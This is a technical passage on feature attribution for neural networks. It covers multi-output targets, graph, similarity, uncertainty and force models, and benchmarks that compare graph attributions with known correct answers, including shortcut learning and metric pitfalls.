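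Nonlinear transformations of the target make scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model predicts the base-10 logarithm of a price, the baseline price is 10 dollars and the prediction is 10,000 dollars, with scores of 1 and 2 for two features. In dollars, the first feature multiplies the price by 10 and the second by 100. The first feature adds 90 dollars if it is applied before the second and 9,000 dollars if it is applied after, so its score of 1 doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of money.

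## Outputs that are not a single number

Choosing a reference value requires a single predicted quantity to compare with it. Many models return several numbers, and some return a map, a set or text. The user first has to turn such an output into a single number, and how they do this changes the attribution scores.

Suppose a model has two input features, both equal to 1, and two outputs:

$$y_1 = 3x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = -3x_1 + x_2$$

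Against a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give these scores:

| Number to explain | Value | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| $y_2$ | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| $y_1 + y_2$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $y_1 - y_2$ | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| $y_1^2 + y_2^2$ | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The effects of $x_1$ on the two outputs cancel in the sum, and those of $x_2$ cancel in the difference. The sum of squares shows that $x_1$ matters most, but not that it moves the outputs in opposite directions.

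The scores for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are enough to work out the next two rows. Both methods are linear in the function they explain, so the scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of their scores. If there are only a few outputs, keeping the scores for each one is safer than adding up the outputs first. The last row needs a new calculation, as does any other nonlinear function of the outputs.

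### Nodes, edges and cliques

When a GNN predicts a value for every node, the simplest choice is to explain one node at a time. Lee and Mitrai (2026), in *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems*, trained a GCN to predict the best flow rate into a chemical reactor at each of 20 time points, which a solver would otherwise compute. Each variable and constraint of the control problem is a node, and an edge joins a variable to every constraint that contains it. To explain one flow rate, they used GNNExplainer with the squared difference between the masked and original predictions in place of the cross-entropy. This objective keeps edges that preserve the prediction, whether they raise or lower it, so the edge weights have no sign.

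Lee and Mitrai examined the first flow rate in one test problem. Two of the five highest-weighted edges connect it to the limits on how fast the flow may rise and fall. Only the limit on falling was binding in the solver's solution, but the edge to the limit on rising had the higher weight (0.90 against 0.85). Two more of the five edges concern the end of the time horizon. They suspect that these appear because the readout adds the average over all nodes to each node's own state, or because the mask search stopped at a local optimum. The masked graphs reproduced the 20 predictions with an average error of 0.34 litres per minute, but nobody knows the correct explanation, so the ranking has only been checked by inspection.

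Explaining each flow rate separately also leaves out changes over time. To find out why the flow drops between two time points, one has to explain the difference between the two outputs. Masks are not linear in the output, so subtracting one mask from the other doesn't explain that difference, and one has to run the search again with the difference as the target.

*NuGraph2 with Explainability* (Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues, 2025) explains groups of nodes instead. The network classifies hits, the points where particles deposited energy in a neutrino detector, by particle type. Voetberg and colleagues restricted GNNExplainer's objective to the hits of one true class, or to the hits that the network misclassified. For one event, they report how much the output changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the explanation is removed and when only the explanation is kept. The first change should be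 large and the second small, but both were about 0.95 in all eight variants, and the edge weights were nearly uniform. They attribute this to redundant edges, since an algorithm connects nearby hits without regard to physics. Summing the objective over many hits may make the problem worse, because an edge's effects can cancel out when it helps one hit and harms another, like $x_1$ in the sum above.

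For an edge-level output, attribution explains the score of one pair of nodes. Anakok and colleagues mention a proposal to explain such predictions with Deconvolution, a method from image networks that highlights the most strongly activated features or edges. These activations aren't shares of the score, so they don't satisfy completeness. If the readout multiplies the two node states, the score is a similarity, and each part of it belongs to a pair of features.

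A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to each other. *ARM-Explainer* (Sharman and Hassini, 2025) studies a GNN that helps find the largest clique in a graph. The GNN gives each node a probability of belonging to the clique. A fixed rule then goes through the nodes from the highest probability to the lowest, keeping each node that is connected to all those already kept. Suppose the top two nodes have probabilities of 1 and 0.8 and no edge between them. The rule skips the second node, so an attribution of its 0.8 explains a high score for a node that isn't in the answer.

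Gradient × Input gives every feature a score of zero for the node where the search starts, which is the node with the highest raw output. The network rescales its raw outputs so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so this node's probability stays at 1 when its raw output changes slightly, and its gradient is zero. Explaining the raw output avoids this, but still leaves out the rule.

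Sharman and Hassini search many graphs for rules that link ranges of node features to the network's predictions, instead of scoring individual graphs. Their eight best rules had a median confidence of 0.49, so a typical rule's conclusion held in about half of the cases that met its condition. This was about 2.4 times as often as without the condition. Such rules describe the network's general tendencies and can't explain why it chose a particular clique.

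### Segmentation maps and detected objects

A segmentation network gives every pixel a score for each class. To explain why it marked a region as "dog", one can add up the "dog" scores in that region and apply Grad-CAM to the sum. This may not separate two dogs in the same picture. Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradients over all positions, so if both dogs activate the same feature maps equally, they get the same scores, even though the sum covers only one of them. Multiplying each position's activation by its own gradient, as Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues do for nodes, separates them.

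An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class score and four coordinates. The class score can be explained as in any classifier, but each coordinate is a regression output in pixels, so it needs a reference value. Detectors usually discard boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, so hiding part of the image can make the box being explained disappear or replace it with another. A deletion-based method such as the Shapley value therefore needs a rule for deciding which new box, if any, corresponds to the old one. For example, it could take the box with the largest overlap and count a missing box as zero. The resulting attributions depend on this rule as well as on the detector.

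### Similarity between two inputs

Similarity models turn each of two inputs into a list of numbers, its embedding, and compare the embeddings. Suppose a picture shows a cat and a dog, the caption mentions both, and the similarity is 4. One model might match each word to the right animal and give 2 to each correct pair, while another might match "cat" to the dog and "dog" to the cat and give 2 to each wrong pair. Each word and each animal has a total of 2 in both models, so scores for single features don't show which model matched them correctly.

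The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) concludes that similarity models need scores for pairs of parts, one from each input. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) describes Integrated Gradients as not applicable to such models. That is a little too strong, since one can join the two inputs into one and get scores that satisfy completeness. These scores don't show which parts of the two inputs match, though.

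Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP, which scores pairs. If the similarity is the dot product of two embeddings with $h$ numbers each, BiLRP runs LRP once for each embedding number in each input. It then multiplies the scores and adds them up:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_i^{(m)} \, R_{i'}^{\prime\,(m)}$$

Here $R_i^{(m)}$ is feature $i$'s share of the $m$-th coordinate of the first input's embedding, and the prime marks the second input. In a ReLU network without biases, the shares of each coordinate add up to that coordinate, so the pair scores add up to the dot product.

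Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a network that had learned to count matching digits in two sequences of six. The correct pairs are known, and BiLRP's scores matched them more closely than those of three simpler methods. One of these was BiLRP with $\gamma = 0$, which produced false negative scores.

For photographs, the evidence comes mostly from inspecting the explanations. In one case, a network had matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head, and in another, the similarity between frames of a football video came partly from the corner flag. One observation also led to a measurable prediction. In the network's last feature layer, the similarity between faces depended on little more than the eyes or nose, which suggested that this layer would be poor at telling people apart. Classifiers trained on it identified 19% of faces in one dataset, compared with 62% for those trained on a middle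 layer.

The number of pairs is a practical limit, since two images of 128 by 128 pixels have about 268 million pixel pairs. Eberle and colleagues pool the scores into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves 65,536 patch pairs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) also pools the scores and omits those near zero from the figure, so the connections shown no longer add up exactly to the similarity.

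Many models use the cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings. If the embeddings are (3, 4) and (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. If the 4 were 0, the dot product would still be 3, but the cosine would rise to 1. The features that produced the 4 lowered the similarity without matching or contradicting anything in the other input, so pairs of features, one from each input, can't account for the whole cosine.

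*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) explains CLIP, a model trained to give pictures and their captions similar embeddings. Its method, FIxLIP, hides random image patches and words and fits scores to the resulting similarities. It scores single patches and words, pairs within the image or the text, and pairs across the two. With 196 patches and 30 words there are 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs FIxLIP scores only some of them.

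To test FIxLIP, the researchers tiled four pictures into one image, named between one and four of the objects in the caption, and measured how much of the explanation fell on the right pairs of patches and words. A random explanation scores 0.25. With four objects, the single-feature method Grad-ECLIP scored 0.28, Shapley values 0.37, and FIxLIP between 0.81 and 0.86. XCLIP, which scores only pairs across the two inputs, scored highest, at 0.92. But when the researchers removed patches and words in order of importance, XCLIP's ranking was poor, which they attribute to the effects it leaves out. The tiled test assumes that CLIP matches words to the right objects.

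*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) derives pair scores from existing single-feature methods. On the same kind of test, its version of one such method scored 0.86 to 0.89 for CLIP and ran much faster than earlier pair methods.

### Predictive uncertainty

A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task and take the variance of their predictions. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley et al., 2024) attributes this variance to pairs of features. A variance is a sum of products of predictions, so the method attributes each product the way BiLRP does. The resulting pair scores are the covariances of the networks' ordinary attribution scores.

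For example, suppose one network predicts 6, with scores of 5 and 1 for two features, and another predicts 4, with scores of 1 and 3. The scores have a variance of 4 for the first feature and 1 for the second, and their covariance is −2. The covariance counts twice, once for each order of the pair, so the variance of the predictions is 4 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 1. The networks disagree about both features, but the disagreements partly cancel when the scores are added.

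To get one score per feature, Bley and colleagues either keep only the variances (4 and 1) or add each feature's covariances to its variance (2 and −1). Only the second pair of scores adds up to 1, but the variances alone did better when they removed features in order of importance and tracked how fast the uncertainty fell. On seven regression datasets, the area under the uncertainty curve averaged 0.269 for the variances and 0.284 with the covariances included, where lower is better. Applying LRP directly to the variance was only slightly worse, at 0.288.

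In one experiment, researchers trained networks to classify faces as male or female without any pictures of people wearing glasses. For pictures with glasses, the attribution method assigned much of the networks' uncertainty to the glasses, and this share fell after further training on such pictures. This is better evidence for the method than inspecting attributions alone, because the researchers had created the cause of the uncertainty.

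Explaining the uncertainty of a model with several outputs again requires choosing a single number to explain. For forecasts of the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices, Bley and colleagues add up the variances of the hourly predictions. Suppose there are only two hours and two networks, and one network predicts 10 euros more than the other for the first hour and 10 euros less for the second. The sum of the variances is 50, but the variance of the average price is zero because both networks predict the same average. Someone who buys a constant amount of power all day would want the uncertainty of the average explained.

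Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, tested explanations of uncertainty by altering inputs. When they moved one measurement in a wine dataset far outside its usual range, it rose in the uncertainty ranking, as expected, with LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, but fell with LIME and sampled Shapley values. The scores from these last two methods vary somewhat from run to run, and this noise enters the covariance as if it were disagreement between networks. On images of handwritten digits, inverting the colours of random patches lowered the patches' rank with every method tested. Either the explanations are wrong, or the test is wrong to assume that inverting patches makes the network less certain.

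Attribution scores for a model's uncertainty don't replace scores for its prediction. Schiller and colleagues give the example of an unusually large house, whose size is a main reason for both its predicted price and the uncertainty about that price. Letzgus and colleagues called it an open question how to combine the two kinds of score in a single explanation.

### Forces

Chemists use networks called potentials to predict a molecule's energy $E$ from the positions of its atoms. The force on atom $k$ along the $x$ axis is the negative slope of the energy:

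$$F_{k,x} = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_k}$$

An attribution of the energy doesn't explain the force. Suppose an atom sits midway between two identical neighbours. Each neighbour has an energy score of −3 electronvolts and pulls the atom towards itself with a force of 2 electronvolts per ångström. Because they pull in opposite directions, their force scores are 2 and −2, which add up to zero. Conversely, a term that doesn't change with position can have a large energy score but has no effect on any force.

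*Group-theoretical high-order rotational invariants for structural representations* (2019) shows that the force in a linear potential is a weighted sum with the same weights as the energy, but with each structural feature replaced by its negative derivative with respect to atomic position. The force can therefore be divided exactly among the features, with each term giving one feature's share.

To attribute the force a neural network predicts on an atom, one could divide the predicted energy into scores and differentiate each score with respect to the atom's position. *Peering inside the black box* (2024) computes such energy scores for groups of particles by adding up GNN-LRP's scores for walks. If the scores add up to the energy in every arrangement of the atoms, their negative derivatives add up to the force. But if moving an atom raises one group's score by 2 and lowers another's by 2,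 the derivatives look like two opposing forces, although the energy stays the same and the method may only have divided it differently. Applying an attribution method to the force itself avoids this problem, but little work seems to have tried it.

Attributing a force also requires choosing a direction. Scores for the force along the $x$ axis change when the molecule is rotated, but scores for the force along a particular bond don't, provided that the method and its baseline treat all orientations alike. *MatSciML* (2023) notes that some models predict forces directly rather than deriving them from the energy. An energy attribution from another model doesn't explain how these models work.

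### Generated text

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Choosing each token is a classification over the model's whole vocabulary, so one can explain the token's logit, margin or probability as for any other class. For the whole answer, the usual number to explain is its log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

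This sum measures how likely the exact wording is, which may not be what the user cares about. Suppose someone asks for a polite reply about whether two medicines are safe together, and the answer is "No" followed by 50 more tokens. Removing one medicine's name from the prompt lowers the probability of "No" from 0.9 to 0.1, which lowers its log-probability by 2.2. Removing the request for politeness lowers the log-probability of each later token by 0.05, or 2.5 in total. The request for politeness gets the higher score, although the medicine's name decided the answer.

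Explaining the tokens one by one has a different weakness. The tokens after "No" depend largely on it, so their attributions may highlight "No" rather than the words in the prompt that led to it.

Another method is to have the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. This allows for changes in wording, but the scores depend on the similarity measure as well as on the language model. If the measure rates "safe" and "not safe" as nearly the same, the medicine's name again gets a low score.

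## Experiments on graph classification with a known correct attribution

Eberle and colleagues could check their explanations of matching digits against the correct pairs, but for photographs they mostly had to rely on inspection. Someone would have to decide which pixels identify a horse, and Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues consider such judgements subjective and expensive to collect. No such judgement is needed for graphs when a rule defines the label. A program can search a molecule for a benzene ring, label the molecule 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise, and list the six ring atoms. These atoms are the correct attribution, and an attribution method should give them the highest scores if the network has learned the rule.

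Most benchmarks use AUROC to measure the agreement. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen atom of the pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen atom outside it, with ties counting half. Suppose a molecule has 20 atoms and six of them form the ring, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 pairs of a ring atom and an outside atom. If one ring atom scores below all 14 outside atoms and the other five score above them, 70 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't test completeness. It is also undefined for a molecule without the pattern, because there are no pairs to compare.

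### The benchmark of 2020

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested attribution methods on eight tasks:

| Tasks | Graphs | The network predicts | Correct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| benzene; fluoride and carbonyl; unbranched alkane and carbonyl; amine, ether and benzene | drug-like molecules | whether all the named groups are present | the atoms of those groups |
| BA-Shapes, BA-Community, Tree-Grid | synthetic graphs with small motifs attached | each node's role in a motif | the nodes of the motif |
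| Crippen LogP | 1,127 molecules | a measure of solubility | a weight for each atom |

McCloskey and colleagues built the molecular classification datasets so that a network can't predict every label from a single functional group. For fluoride and carbonyl, they chose 1,200 molecules with both groups, 1,200 with only the fluoride, 1,200 with only the carbonyl and 1,200 with neither. A network that detects only fluoride is wrong on a quarter of these molecules.

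If a molecule contains two benzene rings, the network needs only one of them, so Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues accept either ring or both as correct and keep the best value. Keeping the best value also raises the scores of random attributions somewhat above 0.5, so the fair baseline is their random control.

The regression task uses the Crippen model, a formula for how a substance divides between water and octanol, an oily liquid. The formula adds up one weight per atom, so a correct attribution gives each atom its weight. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues compare the scores with the weights using Kendall's tau, the share of atom pairs that the scores and weights rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If the weights are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3 and the scores are 40, 10 and 5, tau is 1, although the scores are far too large and the last one has the wrong sign. The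 test therefore measures only the ranking of the atoms and ignores scale and sign, which both matter in regression. CAM did well on this task too, although it did badly on LogP in later work.

The networks were a GCN, an MPNN, a GAT and Graph Nets. The methods were CAM, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients with a null graph, Grad-CAM on the last layer, Grad-CAM averaged over all layers, attention weights (for the GAT only) and SmoothGrad, which averages Gradient × Input over 100 noisy copies of the input. For each combination of network type, method and task, the researchers tried 195 model configurations and kept the 10% that predicted best, all with a predictive performance above 95%. A method's accuracy is its mean agreement over these roughly 20 networks, and its consistency is how little the agreement varies among them.

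CAM and Integrated Gradients were the most accurate methods, and 90% of the pairwise comparisons supporting this were statistically significant. They also varied least between configurations, but only 37.5% of the comparisons supporting that were significant. The GCN was the easiest network to explain on average, with even fewer significant comparisons (31.7%). Grad-CAM did best on the synthetic graphs whose only information is in their edges. Results for Graph Nets varied widely, perhaps because their state for the whole graph absorbs information that other networks keep in the nodes.

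Attention weights did poorly as attributions, and most other methods also did worse on the GAT than on the other networks. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested only a plain average of the attention weights over layers, since GATT appeared four years later.

They also noticed that attribution accuracy fell in later training epochs, even when the network wasn't overfitting. Regularisation changed attribution accuracy on some tasks without a matching change in predictive performance. They offer these observations as anecdotes. People usually choose a network by its performance on held-out data, but this doesn't pick out the one whose attributions agree best with the rule.

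### Damaged training data and altered molecules

If a network hasn't learned the rule, a good method should not produce scores that look as if it had. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues call this property faithfulness. They tested it by shuffling anywhere from none to all of the training labels, which produced networks ranging from excellent to useless. They computed Kendall's tau between the networks' predictive performance and the accuracy of their attributions. A tau of 1 means that whenever one network predicts better than another, its attributions are also more accurate. CAM had the highest values overall. For the GCN on the benzene task, the accuracy of Gradient × Input did not closely track predictive performance, so its scores are a poor guide to whether that network has learned to recognize a benzene ring.

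A second experiment added a spurious correlation to the training data. The label depended only on whether a molecule contained a subgraph P, but a growing share of the positive training molecules also contained another subgraph, Q. As this share grew, the networks got worse at recognising P on its own and better at recognising molecules with both, and CAM's scores increasingly matched the atoms of P and Q together. Across five pairs of subgraphs, CAM and Integrated Gradients did best. This test is more useful than the first, since a chemist who suspects a shortcut would want the attribution to reveal it. But the scoring assumes that a misled network uses both subgraphs. If P and Q always occur together in training, a network could predict the label from Q alone, and a faithful method would then give the atoms of P no attribution and score lower as a result.

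The last criterion, stability, is about how a method responds to small input changes that should make no difference. The researchers took 40 test molecules from each of the four classification tasks and altered each molecule in ten ways, keeping the pattern and the predicted class the same. The average change in AUROC was about zero for every method, and CAM had the smallest spread.

### Toxicity alerts

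Chemists have lists of structural alerts, fragments that tend to make a molecule toxic, which can serve as the correct attribution for more realistic labels. Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, used 46 alerts for mutagenicity and 12 for liver damage. Their ranking differed from the 2020 benchmark's. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients did best, especially on Graph Nets and on CMPNN, a network that strengthens the exchange of messages between atoms and bonds. They did not tune the networks' settings, so the ranking may depend on the settings they used.

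The liver data show that attributions can agree with the alerts even when the networks predict poorly. The networks sorted 587 compounds into three classes and got between 38% and 43% right. Always predicting the largest class, which has 230 compounds, would be right about 39% of the time. Yet the accuracy of the attributions was between 0.84 and 0.94. Rao and colleagues conclude that the networks had detected the implicit relationship between structure and toxicity, but a network that hardly beats a constant guess can't have learned much of it.

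Their hardest tasks use pairs of molecules that are nearly alike but have very different properties, and the correct attribution is the part where the two differ. Most attribution methods failed on these tasks. In the classification version, the networks' AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.62, so poor predictions by the networks may explain the failure.

### B-XAIC: molecules with nothing to find

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, return to labels that follow exactly from a rule, but with 50,000 real molecules from the public database ChEMBL. In the seven tasks, a network has to detect:

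- a boron atom
- a phosphorus atom
- any of four halogens
- an indole, which is a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen
- any of 480 fragments known as PAINS, which cause false positives in laboratory screening
- more than four rings
- a ring of more than six atoms

The 2020 benchmark scored only molecules that contain the pattern, as AUROC requires. Proszewska and colleagues also test methods on molecules without the pattern, which make up 98% of the boron task. For these, they expect roughly equal scores for all atoms and count a molecule as a failure if any score lies more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile or below the lower one. They evaluate atoms and bonds separately, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

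They applied 16 methods to a GIN, the network with the best predictions. For ten of these, averaged over the tasks, the results were:

| Method | Atoms, no pattern | Atoms, pattern | Bonds, no pattern | Bonds, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
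| sampled Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 | about 0.60 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 | – | – |
| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 | – | – |
| FastDnX | 0.12 | 0.69 | – | – |

The "no pattern" columns give the share of molecules without outliers, and the "pattern" columns give the AUROC. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method with a modified backward pass. PGMExplainer models the statistical dependence between the input and the prediction, and FastDnX explains a simpler network that imitates the original.

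The gradient methods are best at locating the atoms of a pattern, but they also single out atoms in molecules without the pattern. Proszewska and colleagues explain that the output remains more sensitive to some atoms than to others even when none of them is relevant. Deconvolution's atom scores are free of outliers in 79% of the molecules without a pattern, but its bond scores are free of outliers in only 38%. PGExplainer finds the right bonds more often than any other method, but it also singles out at least one bond in 98% of the molecules without a pattern. The single-atom tasks were the easiest for all methods and the ring tasks the hardest. Some methods also highlighted atoms next to the pattern, probably because message passing spreads information to neighbours.

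The outlier test is a weak check. Suppose a molecule has 30 atoms and a method gives 29 of them a score of 0 and one a score of 0.001. Both quartiles are 0, so the 0.001 is an outlier and the molecule fails, although that score is negligible. If the method instead gives ten atoms a score of 1 and the others 0, the quartiles are 0 and 1, the limit for an outlier is 2.5, and the molecule passes, although a third of it is highlighted. This may partly explain SubgraphX's 0.94, since the method always returns a subgraph. Scores drawn at random between 0 and 1 would also pass nearly every time. A high value in the "no pattern" columns therefore means little unless the method also finds patterns when they exist.

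In B-XAIC, Integrated Gradients still locates patterns well but no longer stands out from simpler gradient methods. It had an advantage in 2020 because Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues had trained their networks on null graphs. The 16 methods in B-XAIC do not include attention weights or CAM, which performed best in 2020, so the benchmark does not test the 2020 results for either.

Following the advice to prefer a GCN does seem to reduce accuracy on larger patterns. The GCN's weighted F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 88% for indoles and 80% for PAINS, compared with 98% and 93% for the GIN. However, the 2020 benchmark used the name "GCN" more broadly. The GAT did worst on both patterns, with 67% and 65%. For indoles, PAINS and both ring tasks, networks that predicted better also tended to have more accurate attributions for atoms, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.93.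 For the single-atom tasks there was almost no correlation.

Even the GIN was weak at detecting large rings. Its weighted F1 on this task was 93%, but only 5.7% of the molecules have such a ring, so a network that always predicted "no" would reach about 92%. The GIN's macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight, was 70%. Low attribution scores on this task are therefore weak evidence against the attribution methods.

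### Evidence outside the planted subgraph

A benchmark of this kind compares an attribution with the rule that produced the label. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object that the network may have learned a different rule. If other evidence predicts the label equally well, a faithful attribution will highlight that evidence, and the benchmark will count it as an error. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, also warns that it isn't always clear whether a model used the planted subgraph.

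Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found shortcuts of this kind in three of the four commonly used datasets they examined. In one of them, every graph is a random graph with either a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a ring of five nodes attached, and the task is to predict which. A house has six edges and the ring has five, so the average number of neighbours per node is always 2.08 in graphs with a house and 2.00 in graphs with a ring. A network can classify every graph correctly from this average without recognising a house.

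Fontanesi and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset, all with perfect accuracy. One was a graph echo state network, whose message-passing weights stay at their initial random values. On the three datasets with a shortcut, its CAM scores had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.81 against the planted motifs. They then defined a second correct answer, the nodes with more than three neighbours, since these raise the average number of neighbours. Against this answer the same scores had an AUROC of 1.00 on all three datasets, so the attribution had correctly shown what the network used. For a GIN on the house dataset, Integrated Gradients had an AUROC of 1.00 against the motif and 0.41 against the well-connected nodes, so the GIN had probably learned the houses.

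The results are less clear on a dataset with grids instead of houses. Integrated Gradients on the GIN scored 0.86 against the motif and 1.00 against the well-connected nodes, while CAM on the same network scored 0.95 and 0.82. Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that Integrated Gradients, rather than the network, favours the well-connected nodes. All nodes in these graphs have the same input features, so the gradient tends to be largest at nodes with many neighbours, whatever rule the network uses.

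A similar shortcut exists in B-XAIC's ring-counting task. In any connected molecule, the number of rings equals the number of bonds minus the number of atoms plus one. A GIN can compute this from the atoms' degrees, because half the degrees add up to the number of bonds:

$$\text{rings} = 1 + \sum_v \Big( \frac{d_v}{2} - 1 \Big)$$

Toluene is a benzene ring with one extra carbon attached. The extra carbon has one neighbour and contributes −½, the ring atom it is attached to has three and contributes +½, and the other five ring atoms contribute nothing. A faithful attribution for a network that counts this way would give five of the six ring atoms a score of zero. It would still have a perfect AUROC, because the only atom outside the ring has the lowest score. The GIN counted rings with a weighted F1 of 99.6%, compared with 87% for the GCN, whose division by the degrees makes this calculation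 harder. The GIN's higher score doesn't prove that it uses the shortcut, but neither its predictions nor its AUROC rules that out.

High predictive performance therefore can't show which evidence a network uses. For the LogP task, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues considered it possible that their networks had learned something other than Crippen's atom weights, but thought the networks' accuracy suggested otherwise.

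### Controls and probes

Balancing a dataset removes only the shortcuts that its makers thought of. With equal numbers of molecules for every combination of fluoride and carbonyl, neither group alone predicts the label. But properties that nobody balanced, such as the number of edges in the house dataset, can still predict it.

Random scores and untrained networks are controls for a different error, in which the attribution method finds the pattern from the graph itself, for instance because patterns tend to have many edges. An untrained network's attributions would then agree with the correct atoms, but Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found only chance agreement. This doesn't answer Faber and colleagues' objection, since attributions for a trained network that uses a shortcut can still match the pattern far better than chance. The echo state network's CAM scores, for example, reached 0.81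 against a motif it wasn't using.

To test the network more directly, Proszewska and colleagues replaced the atoms of the known pattern with carbon and kept the labels. The GIN's F1 score fell from nearly 100% to below 1% for boron, phosphorus and halogens, from 99% to 9% for indoles, and from 94% to 40% for PAINS. The network needs these atoms for the single-atom tasks. For PAINS, it still recognises some molecules without them, so it may rely partly on something else, or the remaining carbon skeleton may be enough.

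They also built artificial molecules by combining atoms at random, and half of these molecules contained the pattern. The molecules lack the features that tend to accompany a halogen or an indole in real compounds, but the GIN still recognised the patterns in 98% to 100% of cases. Together with the carbon test, this is strong evidence that the GIN learned the patterns themselves in the four tasks covered. For PAINS and the ring tasks, the researchers have only the network's performance on ordinary molecules from another database, where counting bonds and atoms would work just as well.

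Scoring only the molecules that the GIN classified correctly changed the atom results by at most 0.06, apart from one method on PAINS. Wrong predictions therefore don't explain the methods' errors, though the GIN may have made its correct predictions without using the planted pattern.

Another approach is to choose patterns that a network can learn. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, extract such patterns from real molecules with the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, which colours each atom by type and then repeatedly recolours it according to its neighbours' colours. An ordinary message-passing network can't tell apart two graphs that end up with the same colours. The method looks for a colour that separates the classes in part of a dataset, keeps only the molecules in that part, and takes the substructure behind the colour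 as the correct attribution. It has produced 15 datasets so far, and the code can generate over 2,000 more. The method guarantees that a network can learn the pattern, but selecting molecules this way may leave other differences between the classes, which the network could use instead.

Faber and colleagues responded by designing new tasks. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* contains three: infection, community and saturation. The saturation task tests negative evidence. The hand-built networks in *WOMBAT* avoid the objection because Matuszek and colleagues know which atoms each network uses. Any error in an attribution therefore comes from the attribution method, but these networks may lack the faults that training produces.

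## Experiments on regression with a known correct attribution

In regression, the correct attribution is a list of amounts rather than the set of atoms or edges used in classification benchmarks, because one atom may add 0.4 to the prediction while its neighbour subtracts 0.3. Few experiments provide these amounts. The four main ones date from 2021 to 2024, which is old for this field, but newer work has not replaced them.

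### Comparing signed amounts

Suppose four atoms contribute 4, 1, 0 and −2 to a predicted value of 3. The table compares five possible explanations with these contributions. AUC (the AUROC of the previous section) requires a yes-or-no label for each atom, so here the three atoms with a nonzero contribution count as correct.

| Explanation | Scores | AUC | Kendall's tau | Pearson correlation | Mean squared error |
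|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct amounts | 4, 1, 0, −2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ten times too large | 40, 10, 0, −20 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 425 |
| each 3 too high | 7, 4, 3, 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| signs removed | 4, 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 4 |
| list of the three atoms | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 4.5 |

The two explanations without signs get a higher AUC than the correct one, because −2 ranks below 0. A benchmark can avoid this by taking absolute values first or by testing positive and negative atoms separately. Even then, AUC doesn't depend on whether an atom that contributes 4 scores higher than one that contributes 1.

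Kendall's tau compares the order of the scores, and the Pearson correlation also compares their spacing. Both are lower when the signs are missing, but both equal 1 for scores that are ten times too large and for the third explanation, in which the last atom has the wrong sign and the total is 15 instead of 3.

Anyone who wants to read the scores as dollars or electronvolts needs the squared error, because it is the only measure that checks the amounts themselves. It requires correct amounts for the same baseline that the method used. The scores 7, 4, 3 and 1 would be right against a baseline in which every atom contributes −3, but the squared error counts them as wrong.

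The squared error also depends on the target's unit. *Multi-Granular Rationale-Guided Molecular LLM for Property Prediction* (2026) scores parts of molecules by masking them. Its classification scores are differences between two probabilities, so they lie between −1 and 1, while its regression scores are in the target's unit and have no bounds. Errors therefore need rescaling before being averaged over several tasks.

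Sometimes only the total for a group of atoms matters. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) sums atom scores within each fragment of a molecule, trying both signed scores and magnitudes. Only the signed sum is the fragment's net contribution, for the same reason as when summing a node's feature scores.

### Five small datasets, with Shapley values as the reference (2021)

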